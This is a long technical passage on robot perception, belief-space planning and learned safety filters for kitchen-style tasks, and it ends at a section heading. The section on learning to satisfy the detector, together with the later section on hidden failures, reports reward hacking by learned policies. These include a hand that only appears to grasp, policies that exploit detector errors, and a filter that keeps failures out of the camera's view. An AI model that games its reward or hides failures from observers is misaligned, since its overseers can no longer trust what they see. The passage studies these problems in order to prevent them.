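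A robot may never discover some of its detector's mistakes. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, describe a robot that has to put a bowl in the sink when the bowl is inside a closed cabinet. The image doesn't show where the bowl is, so the planner keeps sending the robot to the bowl as if it were in the open. In another task, a radio behind the gripper makes it look as if the robot is already holding a book, so the robot drives to the shelf with nothing in its gripper. A VLM's answers can also change sharply from one image to the next, so a robot that replans at every contradiction may spend most of its time replanning.

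### Planning for several possible states

Azran, Navat and Keren's system, RoVLaP, keeps the VLM's probabilities and looks for a plan that works in all the likely states. It works as follows:

1. For each proposition, the system asks the VLM a question that it can answer with "yes", "no" or "unknown", and reads the probability of each answer from the model's output layer.
2. If "unknown" is the most probable answer, the reading p is 0.5. Otherwise p = p_yes / (p_yes + p_no).
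3. The system adds the reading to its current belief β in the form of log-odds: logit(β) ← logit(β) + logit(p), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A reading of 0.5 has log-odds of zero and changes nothing.
4. It multiplies the beliefs to get the probability of each complete state, as if the propositions were independent. It then removes impossible states, such as those with one cup in two places, and rescales the rest.
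5. It keeps the most likely states, in order, until their total probability reaches a threshold θ.
6. A planner searches for a conformant plan, which is a single sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state in the set.

If the VLM assigns probabilities of 0.60 to "yes", 0.15 to "no" and 0.25 to "unknown", the reading is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. The rule for "unknown" can make the reading jump after a small change in these probabilities. With "yes" at 0.45, "unknown" at 0.44 and "no" at 0.11, the reading is also 0.80, but it drops to 0.5 if "yes" and "unknown" swap values.

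Suppose the robot's belief is 0.8 that there is water in the pot and 0.1 that the burner is on. The four possible states then have these probabilities:

| State | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Water in the pot, burner off | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| No water, burner off | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Water in the pot, burner on | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| No water, burner on | 0.02 | 1.00 |

With θ = 0.85, the system keeps the first two states. The pot may already be full and would then overflow if the robot added water, so a safe plan is to empty the pot into the sink, pour in one litre, put the pot on the burner and light the burner. This may waste a litre of water, but it works whether or not the pot was empty. With θ = 0.95, the system also keeps the state with water in the pot and the burner on, so the plan has to begin by turning the burner off.

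A higher threshold covers more cases, but if it is too high, no single plan works in all of them. RoVLaP then searches for the highest threshold at which a plan exists. It takes a new image after each action and replans if the next action's preconditions fail in any state of the set, if the set's probability falls below θ, or if the plan ends without reaching the goal.

### Household results

Azran and colleagues tested RoVLaP on ViPlan's household tasks, using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. They made the tasks harder by removing the simulator's information about objects outside the camera's view. These are the percentages of tasks solved and of tasks in which the first plan was valid:

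| | VLM choosing actions directly | Single readings, with a planner | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, solved | 20 | 40 | 87 |
| Medium, solved | 7 | 21 | 57 |
| Hard, solved | 33 | 0 | 67 |
| Simple, first plan valid | 47 | 40 | 67 |
| Medium, first plan valid | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Hard, first plan valid | 11 | 22 | 22 |

RoVLaP called its planner about twice per task, compared with four to ten times for single readings. On the medium and hard tasks, its first plans were valid no more often than those from single readings, so its advantage on those tasks must have come later, from combining readings or from the replanning rules.

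The differences are large, but the samples seem to be small, since the percentages match counts out of 15, 14 and 9. The results also cover only eight groups of tasks. Azran and colleagues excluded the groups on which the conformant planner sometimes ran forever, regardless of how well any method did on them, but a robot in a real kitchen couldn't leave out such tasks.

### How accurate the detector has to be

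A proposition's error is the distance between the belief and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). The main guarantee is that if the errors of all the propositions add up to less than θ, the true state is in the set, and any conformant plan for the set will work as long as the action definitions are right.

This condition is strict. With 100 propositions and θ = 0.9, the average error has to be below 0.009. One confident mistake, such as a belief of 0.95 that the pot contains water when it is empty, is enough to violate it. The true state may still be in the set when the condition fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

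Azran and colleagues also prove that repeated looks at an unchanging scene eventually bring the total error below θ. Let |F| be the number of propositions, and let ρ be the share of looks in which the least visible proposition can be seen. The proof assumes that whenever a proposition is visible, the VLM gives the correct answer a probability at least γ higher than the wrong one. The number of looks T then has to satisfy

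T > (log |F| − log θ) / (ρC), where C = log[(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)].

With 100 propositions, θ = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, this gives 24 looks, even though the VLM may give the correct answer a probability of only 0.6 each time. But the VLM must give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one in every image. If it mistakes a lamp's reflection for a puddle, each further look increases the robot's confidence in the wrong answer.

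### Ten frames that are worth one

Starting from even odds, one look with a detector that is right with probability 0.8 makes the odds 4 to 1 in favor of its answer. If a second look gives the same answer and the errors in the two looks are independent, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, which gives 16 to 1, or a probability of 16/17 ≈ 0.94.

Ten frames from a camera that hasn't moved for a second add hardly more evidence than one, so if each frame gives a probability of 0.8, the combined probability should stay close to 0.8. Multiplying the odds from all ten frames instead gives 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Independent belief updating overcounts evidence in the same way.

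Overcounting also removes the benefit of planning for several states. At odds of a million to one, the states in which the pot is empty are too unlikely to enter the set even at θ = 0.99, so the robot again trusts a single reading. RoVLaP reduces the problem by taking one image per action, since the robot has often moved between images. This doesn't help a robot that stands at the hob and watches a pot.

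Adding log-odds causes another problem for boiling(pot), because the water changes while the robot watches. If the robot takes one reading a second and each reading puts the probability of boiling at 0.2 for five minutes, the water must then boil for another five minutes, with readings of 0.8, before the belief returns to even odds. A hidden Markov filter avoids this by allowing for change between readings. Adding log-odds is better suited to facts that stay the same until the robot acts, such as whether the pot contains water. Even then, the robot should count only one look from each camera position.

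### What a set of states can and can't absorb

Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, study the set of likely states more closely, using one image at a time. They first calibrate the VLM by fitting a curve to labelled images that corrects its probabilities. They then compare the single most likely state with the smallest set of states that has a total probability of at least 0.9. With GPT-4.1, the results were:

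| | Rendered blocks | Groceries on tables | Simulated homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely state is the true one | 79% | 28% | 52% |
| Set contains the true state | 93% | 78% | 86% |
| Average number of states in the set | 4 | 27 | 1,039 |

The set contained the true state far more often than a single guess was correct. But for the groceries it did so only 78 per cent of the time, not the nominal 90 per cent, so an engineer has to measure this rate in the robot's own surroundings.

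In the planning tests, the most likely state was entirely correct in only 200 of 1,200 block scenes, and plans based on it succeeded in exactly those 200. Planning for the largest set of states that allowed a plan raised success from 17 to 33 per cent for the blocks and from 71 to 80 per cent for the groceries. The gain for blocks depended on rules about which states are possible, such as that a block can rest on only one thing. With a weaker version of these rules, success fell to 16 per cent. The method also didn't help when the detector provided hardly any information. With two small open models, about one groceries task in ten succeeded whichever planning method was used.

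Azran and Keren also simulated a disturbance, such as bad lighting, that corrupts several propositions at once. The sets grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size, but they still contained the true state in 84 to 98 per cent of cases. The single best guess was right in as few as 4 per cent. This is good evidence that the method tolerates errors shared between propositions in one image. The simulation didn't test errors repeated from frame to frame, because it gave the system the correct probability for each proposition, and repeated frames make those probabilities wrong.

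### Writing the uncertainty into the formula

The earlier *Perception-based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps* (Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues, 2020) plans for robots that move among landmarks whose positions and types are uncertain. In one example, a drone has to deliver supplies to people and cars in a given order without hitting any poles. Each predicate in the task includes its own required probability, so the user can demand more certainty about avoiding a danger than about reaching a goal. For the kitchen, an engineer could require a probability of at least 0.9 that the pot is boiling and at most 0.01 that it has spilled. RoVLaP instead applies a single threshold to the whole state.

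Kantaros and colleagues also plan movements that reduce uncertainty about position. Under their assumptions, the planner can calculate the reduction before the robots take any measurements. If the variance of a landmark's position is 4 and the sensor's variance is 1, a measurement reduces the variance to 1/(1/4 + 1/1) = 0.8, whatever the measured value is. The robots replan only when the map they build differs significantly from the predicted one.

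The same calculation doesn't work for labels, because an image can make the robot either more or less sure that a patch is water. Kantaros and colleagues also assume that a landmark's label is equally easy to recognise from any position within range. This assumption is poor for clear water on a dark hob, which may be visible only when light reflects off it at the right angle.

### When to look again

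Although the robot can't predict what it will see, it can calculate how useful a look will be on average, as long as it knows the detector's error rates. For each possible reading o, it finds the action a that would then have the lowest expected cost. The value of the look is

V = minₐ E[cost(a)] − Σₒ P(o) minₐ E[cost(a) | o],

and the look is worth taking if V is greater than the cost of moving the camera.

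Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that there is water in the pot. Emptying and refilling the pot to be safe takes four minutes. Lighting the burner under an empty pot ruins the pot, which the engineer counts as a loss of 60 minutes. Lighting the burner now therefore has an expected loss of 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes, so if the robot does not look again, refilling the pot first is better.

Alternatively, the robot can move its camera above the pot, where the detector is right 95 per cent of the time. The detector will report water with probability 0.86. If it does, the chance that the pot is empty is only 0.6 per cent, so the robot can light the burner with an expected loss of about 0.35 minutes. If the detector reports no water, the robot refills the pot, which takes 4 minutes. The average loss is 0.86 × 0.35 + 0.14 × 4 = 0.86 minutes, compared with 4 minutes if the robot doesn't move the camera.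 Moving it is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than about three minutes.

If the robot had already been 99.9 per cent sure that the pot held water, looking would have had no value. Even if the detector then reported no water, the chance of an empty pot would be only 1.9 per cent, and lighting the burner would still be the better choice. A second frame from the same position is also nearly worthless. A new view helps only if it could change the robot's decision and its errors differ from those of the old view.

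Neither RoVLaP nor the single-image method chooses where to look, but Azran and Keren tested the effect of one additional observation in 115 simulated household tasks with hidden objects. It raised success from 72 to 80 per cent when the robot planned from its best guess, and from 93 to 96.5 per cent when it planned for a set of possible states. The observation carried no penalty and was always correct, so these gains are optimistic estimates of what a real observation would add.

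### Learning to satisfy the detector

In reinforcement learning, the detector's output can serve as the reward. Training then reinforces any behaviour that makes the detector output "true", even if the proposition is false.

In 2017, OpenAI reported training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgments of short video clips. The hand instead learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging the clips had a single view and couldn't tell how far away the hand was, so the researchers added visual cues for depth.

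A robot rewarded when its detector outputs boiling(pot) could learn to shake the pot instead of heating it. Shaking makes the surface of cold water churn within a second, while boiling it takes minutes. If no demonstration showed anyone shaking cold water, the detector's training did not require it to distinguish shaken water from boiling water.

Testing the detector on held-out recordings wouldn't reveal this, because its accuracy there is an average over the situations in those recordings, and training changes the policy (the robot's learned rule for choosing actions), which changes how often each situation occurs. Suppose the detector is wrong only about shaken pots, which appear in one frame in a thousand. It scores 99.9 per cent on the recordings, but training can produce a robot that shakes the pot in every run, so that the detector is wrong every time.

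Something similar happens with VLMs. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on a nut-assembly task using only rewards from a VLM. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task, because the VLM often reported success too early. *RoboReward* reports two errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google DeepMind trained on robot data. The model gave five out of five to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above, and two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

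### When the detector ranks every run correctly

A policy can learn the wrong behaviour even if the detector scores every success above every failure. *CriticHack* (2026) trained a robot to open a particular drawer, using scores from a reward model called Robometer. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but it also opened a different drawer 10.9 points more often. When the simulator supplied the true result as the reward, only the success rate rose. The effect also appeared on a physical robot and with the reward model from RoboReward, whose training data included videos paired with the wrong command.

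The explanation is that opening the wrong drawer scores lower than a success but much higher than the usual failure, in which the robot achieves very little. A simple model of training shows how this works. Let each outcome's share of runs, x, change by ηx(r − r̄), where r is its score, r̄ is the average score and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.5, invented numbers for the kitchen give:

| Outcome | Score | Share before | Share after one step |
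|---|---|---|---|
| Boils the right pot | 0.9 | 30% | 37.5% |
| Boils a different pot | 0.7 | 10% | 11.5% |
| Never lights the burner | 0.1 | 60% | 51% |

The average score at the start is 0.4, so both outcomes that score above it become more common. A threshold of 0.8 would separate successes from failures perfectly, so this detector would pass any accuracy test. In this model, boiling the wrong pot becomes less common once the average score passes 0.7, but training may stop long before then.

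*CriticHack* uses this to derive a check that needs only runs of the untrained policy. The engineer compares the score of each kind of failure with the scores of the runs that failure could replace. The check can't cover behaviour that appears only later in training, which may include shaking the pot.

### Random errors and errors a policy can find

Random errors usually do less harm than systematic ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models learned from imperfect automatic checks. In one set of experiments, most models still learned, sometimes more slowly, when up to 40 per cent of the rewards were flipped, although one collapsed at 30 per cent. A systematic false alarm is more dangerous if the policy can reach the situation that triggers it. In another experiment, the judge grading mathematics answers accepted some empty ones. Training collapsed in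 5 of 10 runs, and 88 per cent of the false alarms were for empty answers.

These experiments didn't involve robots, but the distinction applies to robots too. A robot can't exploit a false "boiling" report caused by random camera noise, but it can exploit one that shaking the pot produces every time.

One remedy is to require more confidence before giving a reward. *VLAW* (2026) fine-tuned a small VLM to judge whether a robot's run had succeeded. Its plain yes-or-no answers were too often "yes", so *VLAW* counted a run as a success only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8, which substantially reduced false alarms. In the example with two pots, the same threshold would remove the reward for boiling the wrong one, but it wouldn't help with a shaken pot that the detector scores at 0.95.

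Another remedy is to keep retraining the detector on states the current policy visits. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), a classifier learns from examples of success and uses the policy's states as negative examples. This gave better results than a fixed classifier whose negative examples came from random behaviour.

To see why, let g(s) be the share of success images that show situation s, and π(s) the share of the policy's images that do. If a classifier trains on equal numbers of both, its best possible output is

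g(s) / (g(s) + π(s)).

Suppose all the success images show boiling water, while 30 per cent of the policy's images show shaken cold water and 5 per cent show boiling water. The classifier's output is 0 for shaken water and 1/1.05 = 0.95 for boiling water, so the policy no longer gets reward for shaking. Later, when all the policy's images show boiling water, the output for boiling water falls to 0.5, because every success also appears among the negative examples. The classifier is then poorly suited to deciding when the robot should switch off the burner.

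Retraining can't add information that the camera doesn't capture. If shaken and boiling water looked exactly the same, both would get an output of 1/1.35 = 0.74, and shaking would pay as well as boiling. The simulated hand had this problem, which is why it took depth cues to solve it. (A policy may also learn to keep a failure out of the camera's view, which matters most for forbidden events such as spills.)

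### Giving the formula directly to the policy

A robot can also take a formula as its instruction without using separate detectors. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents TL-VLA, a vision–language–action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. TL-VLA's instruction is a temporal-logic formula with time limits instead of a sentence. For example, F[0,H](on(cup, tray) ∧ closed(drawer)) means that at some moment within H steps the cup is on the tray and the drawer is closed.

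A program turns the formula into a graph with a node for each operator and predicate, and a network encodes the graph as vectors. A fusion module links these vectors to the features of the current images, and an action module produces the movements. Training the model to imitate demonstrations teaches the fusion module to connect the predicate on(cup, tray) to the image. Liu and colleagues pretrain the image model and the graph encoder on robot data but train a new fusion module for each set of tasks.

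The training objective compares the robot's movements with the demonstrator's and includes no term for whether a predicate is true. The model therefore needs to recognise that the cup is on the tray only to the extent that this affects the next movement. The graph doesn't show which conditions already hold, so the model has to infer them from the current images.

In a benchmark called CALVIN, a simulated arm had to complete five tasks in a row, receiving the instruction for one task at a time:

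| Pretraining on robot data | Instruction | Average tasks completed | All five completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sentence | 3.49 | 48.6% |
| None | Formula | 2.69 | 30.8% |
| Movements only | Sentence | 3.61 | 53.5% |
| Movements only | Formula | 3.58 | 54.5% |
| Movements and the formula's meaning and structure | Formula | 3.80 | 62.3% |

Replacing sentences with formulas improved the results only when the model had pretraining designed for formulas. It made them worse without pretraining and hardly changed them with ordinary pretraining. On another benchmark, with formulas that the model hadn't seen in training, it satisfied the formula on the first attempt in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for a model given sentences. With 256 attempts the figures were 60 and 37 per cent, but these relied on the simulator to check which attempts had worked. Liu and colleagues ran all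 the tests in simulation and trained each model only once.

An engineer can still read and edit the formula, but can't inspect the predicates as they could with separate detectors. TL-VLA doesn't output a truth value for boiling(pot). If the robot takes the pot off too early, the engineer can't tell whether it misjudged the water or chose the wrong movement. A small classifier trained on the model's internal features might recover a truth value, but it would need the same labels as an ordinary detector, and the policy might not use the information the classifier finds.

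To monitor such a robot, the engineer therefore still has to build detectors for boiling(pot) and spilled(pot) and run them while the robot works. If training used a detector for rewards, the monitor should use a different one, preferably with another camera or sensor, because the policy may have learned to produce situations that the first detector gets wrong.

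## Detecting and preventing a forbidden event such as a spill

Detecting boiling(pot) late does little harm, but even a perfect detector with no delay can't prevent a spill, because spilled(pot) becomes true only once the pot has spilled.

Spills are also rare in demonstrations, and staged ones cover only the causes someone thought of. Water boils in much the same way in every pot, but it can spill because the robot overfilled the pot, tilted it, carried it too fast, knocked it, or left starchy water on a high flame. A robot trained on spills from tipped pots may not recognize one caused by rising foam.

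To prevent spills, the robot has to recognise states in which a spill is unavoidable and act differently before it reaches them. Suppose it stops abruptly while carrying a full pot. For a moment all the water is still inside, so spilled(pot) is false, but a wave is heading for the rim and the arm can't move fast enough to keep the water in.

### From failures to doomed states

Control engineers use Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability to find the states from which a robot will fail whatever it does. The engineer specifies a failure set, which contains the states in which the failure has already happened, and the method adds these doomed states to form a larger unsafe set. Traditionally this requires equations of motion and a short, exact description of the state, such as a car's position and heading, but nobody has such equations for foam or for sweets in a soft bag.

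*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaced the equations with models learned from recordings. The result is a latent safety filter. A safety filter overrides the robot's planned action when it predicts that failure would otherwise become unavoidable, and this one is called "latent" because it works on the learned models' internal state.

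That internal state comes from a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. Its encoder turns the current camera images into a latent state z, a long list of numbers. Its transition model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action a. Both learn from recordings of images and actions.

A failure classifier ℓ then gives each latent state a score, positive for safe and negative for failure. It trains on labelled frames with the loss

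average over safe frames of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failure frames of max(0, δ + ℓ(z)).

A safe frame adds nothing to the loss once its score is at least δ, and a failure frame adds nothing once its score is at most −δ. The loss averages the safe frames and the failure frames separately, so the failure frames together count as much as the safe ones, however few there are.

The classifier only recognises failures that have happened. The value function V looks ahead, and measures how close the robot will come to failure if it takes the safest actions from now on:

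V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)]}.

The maximum selects the safest action, and E averages over the states that may come next. The minimum keeps the worst moment of the run, which is how the equation expresses "always". The discount γ is just below 1.

Here is the calculation for the full pot, with invented scores and γ = 0.9:

| State | ℓ | Next state if the robot slows down | Next state if it keeps its speed | V |
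|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm water | 1.0 | calm | sloshing | 1.0 |
| Sloshing | 0.6 | calm | wave at the rim | 0.6 |
| Wave at the rim | 0.2 | spilled | spilled | −0.88 |
| Spilled | −1.0 | spilled | spilled | −1.0 |

For the wave, V is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.88. The classifier still scores this state as safe, but V is negative because both actions lead to a spill.

The discount is needed because the equation has several solutions without it. With γ = 1, a value of −0.5 for both calm and sloshing water would also satisfy the equation, although neither state is doomed. But a low γ shortens the warning before a spill. If a pot went through a long series of doomed states, each with a score of 0.2, V would be negative only in the last 17 steps before the spill, which is just over a second at 15 steps a second. With γ = 0.99, it would be negative for the last 178 steps, or about 12 seconds.

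For each action that the robot's usual policy proposes, the filter predicts the next latent state ẑ′ and applies this rule:

- if V(ẑ′) > ε, the robot carries out the proposed action;
- otherwise, it carries out the action that a separate safety policy selects to keep V as high as possible.

In theory ε can be zero, but engineers usually set it slightly higher to allow for numerical errors and delays. With ε = 0.3, the robot in the example may speed up when the water is calm, because the value of sloshing, 0.6, is above ε. If it tries to keep its speed while the water is sloshing, the filter slows it down.

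Nakamura and colleagues used reinforcement learning to compute V and the safety policy, training only on futures that the world model predicted. The recordings therefore have to contain some failures, but the training doesn't cause any more real ones.

### How well the approximation works

Nakamura and colleagues checked their learned unsafe set against the exact one, which is known for a simulated car that must avoid a round obstacle. Their image-based filter separated safe states from unsafe ones with an F1 of 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a similar filter given the car's true state. From 250 starting points where the car could avoid the obstacle, the image-based safety policy succeeded 240 times and the true-state policy 246 times. When the recordings contained no right turns, the image-based filter wrongly marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

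In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one run, V turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when they were down. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the share in which a block fell from 36 to 20 per cent and raised successful lifts from 64 to 80 per cent. An alternative filter that estimated the risk of failure was very sensitive to its threshold. Blocks fell in 28 per cent of runs at one setting and 22 per cent at a stricter one, but at the stricter setting the arm left the task unfinished in 70 per cent of runs.

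### Keeping sweets in a bag

Nakamura and colleagues then tested the filter on a real arm that handled an open bag of Skittles. The constraint was that no sweets should fall out. They used one camera facing the scene and another on the arm's wrist, but neither could see the sweets inside the bag.

The world model was trained on 1,300 recordings. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 a person used it to grasp the bag without spilling, and in 150 a person picked up the bag and spilled sweets on the table. Nakamura and colleagues labelled the visible failures by hand, though they suggest that a vision–language model could do this. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) includes a prompt for a similar job, in which a model judges single frames against a stated constraint. Tilting, toppling and visible spilling count as failures, even after the robot has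 moved away.

When a human operated the robot, the filter's response depended on how the operator held and moved the bag. Without the filter, the operator could empty the bag onto the table by grabbing its closed end and pulling up sharply. The filter's safety policy blocked this pull. When the operator held the closed end and moved the bag from side to side, the filter only slowed the movement. It didn't intervene when the operator lifted the bag by its open end. These were demonstrations without success counts.

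The counts come from two policies trained to imitate people. The weak one learned from 100 recordings in which somebody lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so that nothing could fall out. It therefore learned a dangerous movement that had always appeared harmless. The strong one learned from 100 careful lifts by the middle of the bag. Each policy made 15 successful grasps with the filter and 15 without:

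| Policy | Runs with a spill, no filter | Runs with a spill, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Strong | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

In three of the weak policy's four remaining failures, only one sweet fell out, and in the fourth about a quarter of the bag did. Without the filter, the weak policy often spilled around 85 per cent of the bag. If the filter had no effect, a gap as large as 11 failures to 4 would occur by chance less than 3 per cent of the time, so this is decent evidence that the filter works for the bag it trained on. The filter also didn't hinder the strong policy. But the weak policy still failed in more than a quarter of runs with the filter, which is a lot when the rule forbids any spill.

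To test the filter in unfamiliar conditions, Nakamura and colleagues replayed one recording of a dangerous lift with the filter on. They had trained it only on red bags and a wooden table. It still prevented the spill with green and purple bags of Skittles, and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms, although with the Classic bag it began to intervene before the sweets fell.

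The M&M bags are stiffer and more papery. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder, trained on a huge collection of photographs, recognised an unfamiliar bag as a bag, but that the transition model was trained on too few recordings to predict how a stiffer one moves. If so, a filter used in a kitchen would probably work with a pot of a new colour, but not with milk, which foams up much faster than water. Replaying a single movement can reveal such a weakness but can't measure how often it matters.

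### When the camera can't see the failure

A filter computed from images can also learn to keep a failure out of view instead of preventing it. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this behaviour in a simulated vehicle that warms up on a hot plate, cools down elsewhere, and fails if it becomes too hot. Infrared images show the vehicle's temperature at every moment. Colour images show overheating only once the vehicle has left the plate.

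Both filters in the test learned from 4,000 recordings of random driving. When the vehicle started cool and stationary on the plate, the filter with colour and infrared images drove it off in time, but the filter with only colour images kept it there until it overheated. In the colour recordings, failures were visible only after vehicles drove off the plate, so staying on the plate was the safest action according to the value equation. The colour-only filter had learned to avoid visible failures rather than overheating itself. A kitchen robot with the same fault would hide failures by holding its arm between the camera and the hob.

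Kim and colleagues propose a measurement that can warn of this before anyone trains a filter. Let Y be the safety label and X an image. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The share that the image removes is

[H(Y) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y).

To estimate the share of uncertainty that the images remove, they trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output, calibrated its probabilities and measured its average log loss, which gives a lower bound on that share. For the vehicle, colour images removed 18 per cent of the uncertainty and infrared images 91 per cent.

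Accuracy separates good and bad sensors less clearly than the amount of information they provide. If half of all images are unsafe, a calibrated classifier that is right 87 per cent of the time, with equal confidence in every answer, removes 44 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an image is unsafe. Raising its accuracy by 10 points, to 97 per cent, raises that share by 37 points, to 81 per cent.

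In the hardware test, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and could only move it up or down. The arm had to avoid overheating the wax, and its safe response was to lift the pan. The failure labels came from the infrared camera. Kim and colleagues give the limit as 77 °C but the camera's range as 57 to 72 °C. Colour images removed 22 per cent of the uncertainty, and infrared images removed 80 per cent.

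Their remedy is to use the infrared camera only in training. The encoder receives colour images, but the world model has to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from the latent state. It can do this only if the latent state keeps track of heat, for example by how long the pan has been on the plate. These are the F1 scores for recognising failures in the wax task:

| Cameras | Current state, after five steps of images | Predicted state, 16 steps ahead |
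|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.921 | 0.899 |
| Colour and infrared | 0.999 | 0.986 |
| Colour, with infrared during training | 0.955 | 0.943 |

The filter that used colour alone lifted the pan in only 15 per cent of 20 trials, though its scores don't look disastrous. Its world model wrongly predicted that lifting would lead to a failure, so the safety policy never learned to do it. The filter that had infrared images only in training lifted the pan every time, but often much too early. The filter with a working infrared camera waited until the wax was close to the limit. Training with infrared taught the model that lifting helps, but not exactly when to lift.

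Adding more safety labels helps less if the images don't show the difference between safe and unsafe states. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can separate only states that the encoder keeps apart. It compares three ways to use the labels: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, including them in the world model's own training, and training a separate encoder only on safety. The last two can keep an encoder from discarding a faint puddle, but all three methods require the puddle to be visible in the image.

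### Avoiding what the model doesn't know

The M&M bags exposed a different weakness, since the camera saw the bag well but the prediction was wrong. World models often fail in misleading ways in situations unlike their training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on recordings of a simulated car that never enters a certain forbidden zone. When the model predicts a drive into the zone, the car jumps to a safe spot in the predicted images, so the filter rates the drive as safe.

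Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar doesn't help, because the false prediction looks perfectly ordinary. Seo and colleagues check the step from one state to the next instead. They train K small networks with different starting weights, each of which predicts the next latent state as a probability distribution f_k. The uncertainty of a step is

u = H(average of the f_k) − average of H(f_k),

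where H is a form of entropy. If all the networks predict the same broad spread of outcomes, both terms are equal and u is zero. This is the right result for a step that is random but familiar, such as water slopping about in a pot. If each network confidently predicts a different outcome, the average distribution is much broader than any single one, and u is large.

The filter treats a step as a failure when u exceeds a threshold τ. It replaces the classifier's score with

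min{ℓ(z), κ(τ − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. For example, with κ = 1 and τ = 0.5, a state with a safe score of 0.6 drops to −0.3 if u is 0.8. The value equation stays the same, so the robot also steers away from states that would lead to unfamiliar ones.

Seo and colleagues set τ by measuring u on recordings that the networks hadn't trained on and choosing a value that u exceeds on familiar steps only with a small, known probability. This limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about misses. Networks that learned from the same soft bags could all make the same wrong prediction for a stiff one, and u would stay low. Seo and colleagues report that the filter detected dangerous situations early and kept the robot in familiar states, both in simulation and on a real arm, including when a person steered the arm through the block-stacking game Jenga.

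That policy is sensible when the robot starts in a familiar state. If the pot is new, every step may be uncertain, and the robot has no familiar state to retreat to. It should then stop and ask for help before it picks up the pot.

To correct for prediction errors, the filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one that the next image produces. It then takes the lowest value of V over a range of states, and widens the range when recent predictions have been poor. This suits errors that build up gradually, as when a pot heats faster than predicted, but a sudden splash may be over before the filter has adapted.

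Even in a familiar task, chance can lead to a bad outcome. In simulated manipulation, *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) found that an ordinary latent filter could rely on an optimistic prediction and intervene too late. Its method deliberately disturbs the predicted states and computes the filter against the harmful disturbances.

These filters do not prove that a robot is safe. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes them as useful empirical safeguards "without strict analytic guarantees". Nakamura and colleagues also say that safety is not guaranteed, because errors in the world model, classifier and value function can combine in ways that nobody has yet characterised.

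### Showing the robot what to avoid

An ordinary latent filter has a fixed constraint, so a new household rule would require a new value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the constraint at run time with an example image. In the main test, an arm swept small objects across a table with a brush, and the image showed the objects in an area where they should not go.

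The encoder turns the example image into a latent state c. A small network, the projector, converts c and the current state z into vectors whose cosine similarity reflects the features relevant to the constraint. A state counts as a failure if this similarity is high enough. For the sweeping task, Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector on the objects' positions in 300 labelled recordings. The value function, V(z; c), now also depends on c. During training, c comes from random images in the world model's data, so one filter learns many constraints.

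The engineer sets the threshold for "similar enough" using pairs of images that people judge to show the same failure. With 99 such pairs and a permitted miss rate of 10 per cent, the threshold is the 90th highest similarity among them. A new pair from the same source then has at least a 90 per cent chance of reaching the threshold. This guarantee applies to the similarity score and does not cover any errors in V.

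In a simulated driving test, the adjustable filter kept the car safe from 92 per cent of starting points, about the same as a filter trained for one fixed obstacle. Without the projector, the figure fell to 84 per cent. On the real table, Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 sweeps towards forbidden areas, and the objects came closer than the permitted distance less than 2 per cent of the time. They also chose a forbidden area between two that separate, fixed filters had learned, and only the adjustable filter detected the danger there.

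This flexibility is limited because, as Agrawal and colleagues state, the method assumes that the example comes from images the world model saw in training. It can interpolate between familiar positions of familiar objects, but the tests give no evidence that a photograph of an unfamiliar kind of spill would work. Also, if the example shows a puddle to the left of the pot, a projector trained on positions would rate a puddle on the right as quite different, although both are spills. Training the projector to rate all puddles as similar would take many labelled images of puddles, which the engineer lacks.

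### Writing the rule down

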